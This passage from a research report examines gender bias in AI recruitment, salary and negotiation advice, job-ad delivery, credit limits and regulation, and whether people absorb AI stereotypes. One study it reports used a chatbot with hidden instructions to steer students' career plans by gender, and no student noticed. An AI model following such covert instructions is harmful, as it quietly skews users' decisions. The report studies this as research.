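The models' choices often produced a pay gap between women and men too. Only 36 per cent of the advertisements gave a salary range. Among those, the jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women paid about 9 per cent less than the jobs for which it chose men. For Ministral the gap was 84 log points, or about 57 per cent. Llama 3, the earlier version, instead chose women for jobs that paid about 16 per cent more. Requiring equal interview rates from any of these models would not show an employer which jobs the women were being interviewed for.

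Llama 3.1's choices depended partly on what the job advertisements said. It was more likely to pick the woman when a job offered flexibility or called for empathy, writing or basic typing, and more likely to pick the man when the job involved night shifts, frequent travel, supervision or advanced programming. The model could therefore choose differently for two advertisements in the same occupation because only one mentioned travel.

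### Salary estimates and lists of suitable jobs

AI judgments about pay favour men, and they are more consistent than the judgments above about who deserves a job. When the Bocconi team stated the job seeker's gender, the six models suggested 1.6 per cent less pay for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide.

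The gaps in suggested salaries didn't cancel out across occupations as the differences in scores did. A plausible reason is that a salary suggestion is partly a prediction of what the person would earn, and women earn less on average. The gaps were wider in occupations with more unequal pay, which fits that explanation. But a job seeker may read the suggested salary as an estimate of what the work is worth.

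The results depended somewhat on how the researchers signalled gender. When they used only a first name, five of the six models still suggested less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 suggested more.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) compared how AI models judged the same candidates across several tasks. They took 2,484 public résumés without names and made 12 versions of each, one for a woman and one for a man in each of six ethnic groups. Five models read every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. The models estimated a salary, ranked ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

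Every model, in both roles, estimated higher salaries for the men's versions of the résumés, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The Bocconi figure of 1.6 per cent is within that range, although it came from different models and résumés. As an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o mini estimated an average of $899 more for the men's versions.

The ranked lists of jobs differed much less by gender than the salaries did. For each résumé, GPT-4o mini's top five jobs for the woman and for the man typically had two or three titles in common, but much of this difference may be unrelated to gender, because a model can give different lists in response to the same request. The main gender difference was a slight tilt towards managerial jobs for men. A test of the job lists alone would have missed the salary gap, which appeared in every case.

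Part of the salary gap came from descriptions that Keita and colleagues added. The women's versions included "understanding" and "people manager", while the men's included "technical" and "technical lead". A recruiter could reasonably think that a technical lead earns more, so the main comparison doesn't show the effect of gender alone. The researchers recognised this and ran a further experiment on 300 résumés, varying the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns.

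The male descriptions raised all four models' estimates in both roles. When the descriptions were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimates of three models in the ordinary recruiter role, but of only one in the senior expert role. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Wording therefore accounted for much of the gap, and the Bocconi experiment shows that models can produce different wording for women and men on their own.

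The recommendations for women had more adjectives of warmth and fewer of agency than those for men. Most of that difference matched descriptions that the researchers had inserted into the résumés. A model that repeats a word such as "empathetic" from a résumé is summarising it, so that part of the difference is not further evidence of stereotyping.

### Advice on what to ask for

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent models 86,000 requests for advice on salary negotiation. In the first 6,000, an invented professional aged 35 or 45 stated their gender and asked an open question about negotiating a job offer as a marketing manager, information systems manager or management consultant. The models recommended higher salaries to men than to women for every job and at both ages, by $2,408 on average.

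The other 80,000 requests were split equally among four models and signalled gender only through names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher targets for men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the largest, at $15,915. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between. The average of $5,820 is misleading because without Claude it would be roughly $2,500. Born and colleagues put more weight on the gap's consistent direction than on its average size.

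In the open-ended negotiation advice, women received 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 per cent of the mentions of parental leave. Men received 89 per cent of the mentions of client engagement and 61 per cent of the mentions of stock options. The requests included no information about whether the person had or wanted children.

In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 possible terms of employment by importance. They ranked ten significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men, and only wellness programmes showed no clear difference. The widest gap was for remote or hybrid work, with an odds ratio of 2.32. If remote work made the top ten in half of the lists for men, it would do so in about 70 per cent of the lists for women. Equity in the company had an odds ratio of 0.61, so if it made the top ten in half of the lists for men, it would do so in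 about 38 per cent of those for women.

Born and colleagues also asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people linked a term to caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women relative to men (an absolute correlation of 0.71). The advice thus followed the stereotype that men earn and women look after the family.

One argument for such advice is that women, on average, value flexible work more than men do, as research cited by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi shows, and a good adviser considers what a client is likely to want. Another is that some employers may penalise a woman who asks for as much as a man would, so a lower target could be prudent. But the model could ask the user what she wants before assuming it. When it relies on averages, a woman without children who wants equity in the company gets a worse agenda,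 and a father who would like parental leave may never hear that he could ask for it.

A biased salary figure is fairly easy to catch if two friends compare theirs or the employer publishes its pay scale. Bias in the choice of what to negotiate is harder to notice, since every item is reasonable. Someone who spends the negotiation securing two days a week at home may not realise that she never asked about equity.

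### From answers to hires and pay

None of these experiments followed anyone into a real job. The differences they found would affect women's employment only if employers use such models at the stage tested, act on the scores and don't undo the difference later. A two-point gap could decide who gets the job if a recruiter chooses only the top three candidates, but it would probably matter less if the recruiter interviews everyone above a low pass mark and then ignores the scores.

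Even the extent of use is uncertain. Cruz and colleagues cite a study by the job site Computrabajo in which about four in ten Mexican firms said they used AI, and about half of those used it to recruit, select or evaluate staff. That would be roughly a fifth of firms, but the figures probably overrepresent large companies that hire online. They also don't distinguish a chatbot that scores CVs from software that schedules interviews.

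The advice lowers a woman's pay only if she asks for the amount that the model suggests and the employer pays her less than it would have if she had asked for more. In that case, even the smallest gap, $1,594 in starting salary, would cost her about $18,300 over ten years if pay rises by 3 per cent a year. But she might ignore the advice, or the employer might have a fixed scale. She might also have asked for even less without a chatbot, since research that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite finds that women are less likely to negotiate at all.

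Testing that last possibility requires a human baseline that the audits don't provide. Born and colleagues compared the advice for women with the advice for men, but not with what either would have requested after talking to a friend or a career coach, or without any advice. They say that establishing the effect on careers will take evidence about behaviour over time. One way to get that evidence would be to randomly assign job seekers to advice from a model that knows their gender or from one that doesn't, and then compare the contracts they sign.

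## What investigations of deployed systems have found

Outsiders can test a public model freely, but a company's own system is much harder to examine. A reporter learned about Amazon's recruiting tool from insiders, a regulator demanded the records behind the Apple Card, and researchers studied Facebook by buying advertisements. How investigators got their evidence strongly affected what they could prove.

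### Amazon's recruiting tool

Nearly everything known about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one news story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that rated applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for specific job functions and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. By 2015, the company knew that its ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

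The models were trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. They gave little weight to common skills such as programming, presumably because skills that nearly everyone lists don't distinguish candidates. They gave more weight to incidental wording, favouring verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

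Dastin doesn't say what Amazon's models were trained to predict, so it is unclear whether they copied recruiters' decisions. If they predicted whom Amazon would hire, "women's" would lose points only if Amazon had hired a smaller share of the applicants who used it, and the penalty would suggest that the models had copied those decisions. If they measured how closely a résumé resembled past ones, the word could lose points simply because few applicants were women, regardless of whom recruiters had chosen.

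Amazon edited the programs to ignore those terms, but the programs could still have discriminated based on other words. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random.

It is also unclear whether the tool affected any real application. Amazon said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the rankings when searching for new staff but never relied on them alone. Recruiters may have overlooked some women because of the tool, but nobody has shown that any woman was denied a job because of it, or published the size of the penalty.

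### How a platform chooses who sees a job advertisement

The evidence on job advertising is much stronger, because anyone can buy an advertisement and then check who saw it. The advertiser chooses the audience and the budget, and the platform decides which members of that audience see the ad. Whenever a user is about to see an ad on Facebook, the platform runs an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule for scoring each ad:

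$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants.

Women can miss out on a job ad in this auction because they cost more to reach or because the platform predicts that they are less likely to click. Suppose an employer bids 20 cents a click, the platform predicts that 2 per cent of both women and men will click, and the quality score is zero. The job ad is then worth 0.4 cents each time it is shown. If a shop's rival ad is worth 0.3 cents for a man and 0.5 cents for a woman, men see the job ad and women see the shop's ad because women cost more to reach. Now suppose the rival ad is worth 0.4 cents for everyone, but the platform has learned to predict that 2.5 per cent of men and 1.5 per cent of women will click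 on the job ad. The job ad is then worth 0.5 cents for men and 0.3 cents for women, so again only men see it.

### When women cost more to reach

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, describe a Facebook ad they ran in 191 countries with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The ad was aimed at both men and women over 18, but Facebook showed it to over 20 per cent more men than women, and the gap was especially wide among people in their prime working years. They trace the gap to the price of advertising.

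Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest doesn't explain why Facebook showed it to fewer women. Lambrecht and Tucker also found no sign that fewer women than men used the site. Nor did the gap follow countries' levels of female education, female employment or gender inequality, as it should have if the system had learned local attitudes.

Price was a better explanation for why men saw the ads more often than women. Advertisers pay more to reach women, particularly in the age group where the gap was widest, and data from an online retailer suggested that this is because women who click on an ad are more likely to buy something. The difference in price per click can be tiny. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports a price of around 12 cents for either sex, with clicks from women costing a small fraction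 of a cent more.

A system that buys the cheapest clicks can favour men without having learned any stereotype about women and science. Under the European definitions, this looks like indirect discrimination because a neutral rule puts women at a disadvantage. The evidence that price is the cause is circumstantial, since Lambrecht and Tucker collected the prices separately and couldn't see the rival bids in each auction. But men also saw the ad more often when they ran a similar campaign on three other platforms.

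The usual remedies would not have helped much. Publishing the code would have shown only that the program keeps costs down. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct for the auction by running a separate campaign for women, the platform rejected it because American anti-discrimination law forbids advertisers from aiming a job ad at one sex.

### When the platform predicts who will respond

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) found that raising a Facebook ad's budget increased the share of women who saw it, as would be expected if women cost more to reach. With the same ad and the same chosen audience, men made up over 55 per cent of viewers on a very low budget and under 45 per cent on a high one.

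The researchers found that the content of the ad had a much larger effect. To see whether Facebook was reacting to its users' behaviour or predicting it, they took stereotypically male and female pictures and made them over 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden picture, so software must have classified the image and guessed who would like it.

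Ali and colleagues ran ads for different jobs with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent men for lumber industry jobs and 85 per cent women for supermarket cashier jobs.

Facebook could reply that more men are qualified for lumber work. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, dealt with that objection by comparing jobs that need the same qualifications at employers, or in industries, with different proportions of women:

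| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women are 17.9% of such staff at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women are 62% of such staff at jewellers) |

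Researchers ran pairs of job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn. Each pair advertised similar jobs at two employers, one of which had more women on its staff. Both ads ran at the same time, for the same audience, and the researchers repeated each comparison with three audiences. A driver qualified to deliver pizza is equally qualified to deliver groceries, so the two ads should have been shown to similar proportions of women. On Facebook, women made up a clearly higher share of those who saw the ad from the employer with more women in all nine comparisons. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no clear difference, and the ninth was borderline.

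The finding that LinkedIn's ad delivery wasn't skewed by gender is less certain than the finding that Facebook's was. In one LinkedIn trial, women accounted for 49 per cent of the identifiable views of the Domino's ad and 54 per cent for Instacart. The difference fits the stereotype, but with only about 450 such views per ad, the test couldn't distinguish a gap under about 6.5 percentage points from chance. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers had to infer it from the viewers' county, which LinkedIn withheld for 31 to 44 per cent of views.

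In these trials the advertiser had asked for people likely to apply, which could make employers partly responsible for the skew. So the researchers repeated the Facebook trials and asked only for as many viewers as possible. The gaps shrank but remained clear in at least two of the three trials for each job. This is good evidence that Facebook's own choices produced much of the skew in early 2021. The trials can't show how many women would have applied or been hired if they had seen the ads.

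### The Dutch and French findings against Meta

Global Witness, a campaign group, advertised real jobs on Facebook in the Netherlands, France and other countries in 2022 and 2023. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9 per cent of those who saw ads for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6 per cent of those who saw ads for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a women's rights foundation, took the Dutch results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

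On 18 February 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta Ireland, the company responsible for Facebook in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender in how it showed job ads to Dutch users. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in* explains that the decision rests on Dutch equal treatment law, which is based partly on European law. Unlike the American pairs, Global Witness's figures alone can't separate a stereotype from a difference in qualifications, but they were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Meta accepted that gender could be among the data its algorithm used. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025) reports that the Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

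The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, also found indirect discrimination on 10 October 2025. The complainants were Global Witness and two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). The watchdog gave Meta three months to outline corrective measures (Kumararajah, *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*). Meta rejected the ruling on 4 November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

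Neither body is a court, so a judge could still disagree. Meta has pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, but both rulings concern what Facebook does with an ad after an employer has asked to show it to everyone.

### Meta's correction in the United States

Meta already had a system for correcting its delivery. In 2022 it settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to even out the audiences for housing ads, and it later extended the system voluntarily to ads for jobs and credit. The settlement measures the gap for each ad, which it calls the variance:

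$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|E_g - D_g\right|$$

Here $E_g$ is the share of a group, such as women, in the eligible audience's views of all ads over the last 30 days, and $D_g$ is the group's share of this ad's views. If women account for half of the audience's ad views but 60 per cent of this ad's views, the variance $V$ is 0.1. While an ad runs, the system raises or lowers Meta's bids for different users to reduce $V$. For gender, 91.7 per cent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views must have a variance of no more than 0.1.

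Imana, Shen and colleagues ran 36 pairs of ads, applying the correction to one ad in each pair. The correction reduced variance, mostly by race, since most of the gender gaps were already small. But the corrected ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and each person cost 12 per cent more to reach. In several trials, the audience became more equal even though both groups saw less of the ad.

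The measure also has a loophole because it counts views, not people. If 100 men see a job ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero.

It is unclear whether the correction helps women see job ads. The settlement sets targets only for housing. Without any correction, Black users made up 60 to 65 per cent of the audience for a hair product ad, compared with 55 to 60 per cent when the researchers labelled it as a job ad and 43 to 44 per cent when they labelled it as a housing ad. This suggests that the correction is weaker for job ads, but the test measured race, not gender, and used only one product, which was unrelated to work.

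### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, which set the limits, raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'. Banking Dive quotes Hansson as saying it was "not a gender-discrimination intent but it is a gender-discrimination outcome".

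The *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), by the New York State Department of Financial Services, found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact by the card's issuing bank. The department examined the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. Using regression, it found that women and men with similar credit characteristics had similar results.

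The regulator said couples received different credit limits because spouses who share their money often don't share a credit history. One may be named on the mortgage and hold several cards while the other has a single card. The Apple Card also didn't allow additional users on an account, so each spouse had to apply and be assessed separately. The regulator did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Staff couldn't explain the limits to customers, who had to wait six months before they could appeal, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints.

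The regulator's analysis is better evidence than a few anecdotes, and the regulator had much better access than anyone had to Amazon's tool. But the analysis answers a narrower question than Hansson's. A regression that holds credit history constant compares a woman with a man who has the same history. If women have thinner credit histories because banks once lent mainly to their husbands, they could receive lower limits on average and the regulator would still find no violation. The regulator acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality". It published no average limits or approval rates for women and men, so readers can't tell whether there was such a gap or how large it was.

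### European rules on recruitment systems

All the investigations above began after a company had built or launched its system. The EU's AI Act is meant to impose checks earlier. It classifies AI for employment decisions as high-risk. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* lists recruitment, candidate selection, performance evaluation, promotion and dismissal among the uses covered. The Act's own list also includes placing targeted job advertisements, so its duties may extend to delivery systems like Facebook's.

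Those duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in June the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, partly because the necessary standards and support weren't ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment is in force and moves the date to 2 December 2027. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports that only eight of the 27 member states had named a responsible authority by March 2026.

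From December 2027, high-risk systems will need risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a compliance assessment. Until then, applicants can still rely on the Directive on equal treatment and the data protection rules on fully automated decisions. The Austrian job-seeker case suggests that the data protection rules offer limited protection, since the court accepted the system because advisers could overrule it.

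### New York City's audit law

New York City's law has applied for longer, and its record is poor. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, employers must have an independent bias audit done every year and tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Few of the employers that the student investigators checked had published an audit.

In December 2025, the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city's consumer protection department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's announcement, reposted by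 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the department struggled most when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. Applicants who don't know that software has screened them have little reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has since promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

### Gaps that an average would miss

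Even with full compliance, gaps within occupations could go undetected, because the city's rules require comparisons by sex and race but not by occupation. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average. If 1,000 people saw Ali and colleagues' lumber ad and another 1,000 saw their cashier ad, for example, 950 of the 2,000 viewers would be women, which looks almost balanced. The American settlement with Meta avoids this problem because it requires a separate score for each ad. Against an evenly split audience, the lumber ad would have a variance of 0.40 and the cashier ad 0.35, both far above the limit of 0.1.

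An average across jobs can also suggest bias when a tool treats women and men alike in each job. Suppose a tool passes 20 per cent of applicants for marketing jobs and 60 per cent for warehouse jobs, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 women apply for marketing and the other 20 for the warehouse, while 100 men do the reverse, 28 women and 52 men pass. An auditor who saw only these totals would suspect bias.

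Separate results for each occupation would solve both problems but require a lot of data. Suppose a tool passes 50 per cent of male and 45 per cent of female applicants for electricians' jobs, and one applicant in ten is a woman. An auditor would need about 8,600 applications for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Few employers receive that many for one occupation, though a supplier could pool the records of all its customers. Auditors can also submit as many matched pairs of invented CVs as they need for each job, though such pairs don't reveal indirect discrimination.

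## Whether people absorb stereotypes from AI output

An advertising system can keep women from seeing a job ad without changing anyone's beliefs. AI entrenches stereotypes through culture only if people think or act differently because they saw stereotyped pictures, read stereotyped text or took biased advice. Researchers have run short experiments to test whether this happens. Several of the best known concern race or judgments unrelated to social groups, so they provide only indirect evidence about gender.

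### Search results

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first searched Google Images for "person" in the main languages of 52 countries. The results showed a higher share of men in countries with greater gender inequality (a correlation of 0.50). Men made up about 90 per cent of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey, and about half for Iceland and Finland.

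They then tested how such results affect people by showing 130 Americans image results for four little-known jobs, such as peruker (a wigmaker). For some jobs the results had nine men for every woman, and for others they had equal numbers. Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant for each job. The published test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 39 per cent of the time after seeing mostly men, and about 64 per cent after seeing equal numbers.

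Most participants had guessed that these jobs belonged to men before they saw any pictures. The male-dominated results left that guess roughly unchanged, while the balanced results reversed it, so this experiment mainly showed that balanced pictures can weaken a stereotype. In a follow-up with 137 people, male-dominated results did shift guesses towards men, but results with 70 per cent women shifted them about three times as far towards women.

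The study used obscure jobs because participants had few existing beliefs about them. This probably makes the effect larger than it would be for a familiar job such as nursing, since most people have met several nurses but someone who has never heard of a peruker has only the pictures to go on.

The 2024 experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues used familiar occupations and found a much smaller effect. In it, 423 Americans each spent about 35 minutes searching Google. One group searched for images of occupations, another searched for news text about them, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. Everyone rated the gender they associated with each of 22 occupations, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The image group's average ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of the other two groups. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which the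 text group rated −0.32 and the image group rated −0.62.

Reading news text had no detectable effect compared with looking up an unrelated topic, apples. One reason is that a sentence about a doctor can leave out the doctor's gender, which a photograph rarely does. But images had a stronger effect than text even when the text mentioned gender.

To find out how long the effect lasted, the researchers used an Implicit Association Test, which measured how quickly people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. Right after the task, the image group showed a stronger link than the control group, though its difference from the text group could be due to chance. Three days later, the image group still differed from the control group. This is some evidence of a lasting effect, but Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results suggestive because those scores were less stable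 across their studies than people's stated beliefs.

### Judgments made with AI

Search engines mostly rank pictures that people have made, but Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, built a loop that ran from people to an AI system and back to people. Their main experiment concerned emotions, not gender or race. Fifty volunteers glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but the volunteers answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A program trained on their answers labelled the sets "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. It exaggerated their bias for much the same reason as the programs that label photographs by gender.

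Another 50 people then judged new sets of faces, and saw the program's answer to each set only after giving their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time in the practice rounds, and 61.4 per cent of the time in the last of six rounds with the program. Since they answered first, they can't have been copying, so they had learned to see the faces more as the program did. People who saw other volunteers' answers instead showed no such increase.

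The drift came partly from the program's answers and partly from people's respect for AI. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the program was another person, the figure reached only 55.3 per cent. In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates and a biased one distorted them. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both influenced them equally.

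A third experiment examined gender and race together. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager: a white, Asian or Black man, or a white, Asian or Black woman. Between choices, they saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, three at a time for a second and a half. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent, while it fell slightly in a group that saw abstract patterns instead.

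The effect on gender alone is harder to judge. In totals added up from the published figures, women's share of the choices fell from 46.3 to 41.6 per cent after participants saw the AI pictures, and rose from 50.8 to 52.2 per cent after they saw the patterns. Glickman and Sharot don't report a test of that difference. The experiment also tested only how pictures affect people, since nobody trained a new image generator on the participants' choices.

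*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep an AI system's bias after they stop using it. Participants classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased, for an invented disease, according to which of two colours covered more of the sample. Some had help from a simulated AI system that misclassified every sample of one kind and got all the others right. In an experiment with 199 people, those with AI help misclassified 35 per cent of the samples of that kind, compared with 6 per cent for people working alone. When the help stopped, their error rate on these samples fell to 18 per cent, still above the other group's 5 per cent.

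In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37 to 33 per cent once the AI system was gone, although four in five participants had noticed that the system made mistakes. Practising alone first didn't protect people either, because their error rate rose from 7 to 37 per cent once the advice began.

The bias in these experiments was a mistake about coloured cells, unrelated to gender or race. Participants had no earlier opinion about the disease, and the unassisted part followed in the same session. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), the same two researchers found that a warning about AI errors reduced the effect, but warned participants who had AI help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

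Other evidence suggests that such influence can fade quickly. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues on bids for rental houses. When a biased AI system explained its suggestions, participants' bids became more biased against Black hosts, but the effect disappeared once the suggestions stopped.

### Following a biased hiring tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested racial rather than gender bias in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study of hiring. They had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with recommendations from simulated AI systems that favoured candidates of particular races. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people chose white and non-white applicants equally often when they had no AI help or neutral help. When the system was moderately biased, they favoured the same racial group as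 the system. When it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90 per cent of the time.

Wilson and colleagues found that, in some circumstances, biased recommendations still influenced people who considered them poor or unimportant. This weakens the Austrian court's reasoning that a job seeker's score was acceptable because advisers could overrule it. However, an adviser who has interviewed the job seeker has more information than a study participant with a few résumés, and may disagree with the computer more often.

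Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* links its results to the earlier experiments on emotions and medical diagnosis, and calls the threat to human judgment widespread. In all three lines of research, people followed biased advice. But the published results of the hiring experiment are about choices people made while they could see the recommendations. They show that people defer to a biased tool, not that they adopt its preferences as their own.

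Experiments on gender have had more mixed results. Baumler and Daumé describe one by Peng and colleagues, in which people matched short biographies to occupations using suggestions from a gender-biased AI system. With one type of model, people and AI together were less biased than either alone, and with another they were more biased. Zipperling and colleagues found that people whose own decisions were more gender-biased relied more on a gendered system than on an ungendered one. If that is typical, a stereotyped tool mostly confirms the views of people who already agree with it.

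The influence can also favour women. In the experiment on web developers described earlier, seeing an AI tool's scores led human evaluators to rate the strongest female applicants higher.

### Writing with AI

A person who writes with a chatbot may pass on its stereotypes without believing them. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 123 students, most of them close to graduating. Each read a short biography of an invented student and wrote a career plan for them. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some used a chatbot with neutral instructions, and some used one with hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs.

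The researchers used a classifier to measure the share of sentences in each essay that were "agentic", meaning they described independent, goal-directed or successful behaviour. They also checked whether the person's own sex holds more than 60 per cent of US posts in the recommended job.

| Help with the essay | Agentic sentences, essays about men (%) | Agentic sentences, essays about women (%) | Essays recommending a stereotypical job (%) |
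|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 63.2 | 45.0 |
| Neutral chatbot | 67.6 | 64.4 | 39.0 |
| Biased chatbot | 72.3 | 48.1 | 71.4 |

The biased chatbot made essays about women less agentic but had no clear effect on essays about men, which roughly doubled the gap between the two. None of the 42 students who used the chatbot reported noticing anything unusual.

Students who worked alone also used less agentic language for women than for men, which provides the human baseline that many AI audits lack. Among students who used the neutral chatbot, this gap was small enough to be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a carefully configured assistant may reduce stereotyping, but their evidence is weak because the difference in recommended jobs between the neutral chatbot and no chatbot could also be due to chance. The gap in language narrowed mostly because the essays about men became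 less agentic.

The experiment had only about 20 essays for each combination of chatbot and gender, and the hidden instructions made the bias very strong. When the biased chatbot wrote essays by itself, the gap was 34 percentage points, compared with 2 for the neutral one. The experiment therefore shows that a strong bias can pass into students' work, but not how much passes from an ordinary chatbot. An earlier German-language study by Wambsganss and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, found no significant gender bias in either an AI assistant's suggestions or the students' texts. The students in the new experiment wrote with the chatbot's suggestions available and weren't asked to write another essay later without it.

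Baumler and Daumé tested a subtler kind of help, the single words that a phone keyboard suggests. Their study, which appeared in its final form in April 2026, covered 2,865 short stories by 414 people, of whom 340 had suggestions and 74 did not. Each story had a fixed opening, such as a visit to the doctor or a new president's first 100 days. The suggestions fitted a stereotype in some stories, for example by making the president a man, and went against it in others.

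Suggestions that went against the stereotype sometimes led people to write significantly more stories that went against it too. But these stories never outnumbered stereotypical ones in any scenario, even though every relevant suggestion went against the stereotype. People overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones. The effects on characters' personalities were less clear than those on their gender, and the writer's own gender made no significant difference to which suggestions they accepted.

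Because of this resistance, a tool that suggests men and women equally often can still contribute to unbalanced text. Suppose a keyboard suggests a male president in 50 stories and a female one in another 50. If writers accept the male suggestion 80 per cent of the time and the female one 50 per cent of the time, and otherwise switch to the other gender, 65 of the 100 presidents will be men. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why Baumler and Daumé regard changing the model as only a partial remedy.

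The result seems to conflict with the search experiment, in which a single page of pictures reversed people's guesses. The results probably differ because most people already have a firm mental image of a president but not of a peruker. AI output may therefore have the most influence where people know least, such as with new occupations or jobs a child is hearing about for the first time.

### Paying Johan and Johanna

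People also apply their existing stereotypes to AI systems. *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports a University of Limerick experiment in which 189 people worked with AI assistants in a virtual-reality office and divided real money between themselves and the assistants. The assistants took several forms, including a chatbot, a faceless robot and a human-like figure that was either male ("Johan") or female ("Johanna").

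Participants gave an AI system called Johanna 10.25 per cent less than one called Johan for the same work. They also saw Johanna as less human-like. Both ran on identical technology, which rules out a difference in performance.

The experiment suggests another way a stereotype could enter a feedback loop. Developers use people's preferences in post-training, so if users also rate the same answer lower when it comes from a female-presenting assistant, those ratings could carry the stereotype into the next model. This remains a possibility because the Limerick team measured payments, not ratings. No woman lost money in the experiment, and it doesn't show that working with Johanna changed how anyone would pay a female colleague.

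### From a single session to lasting change

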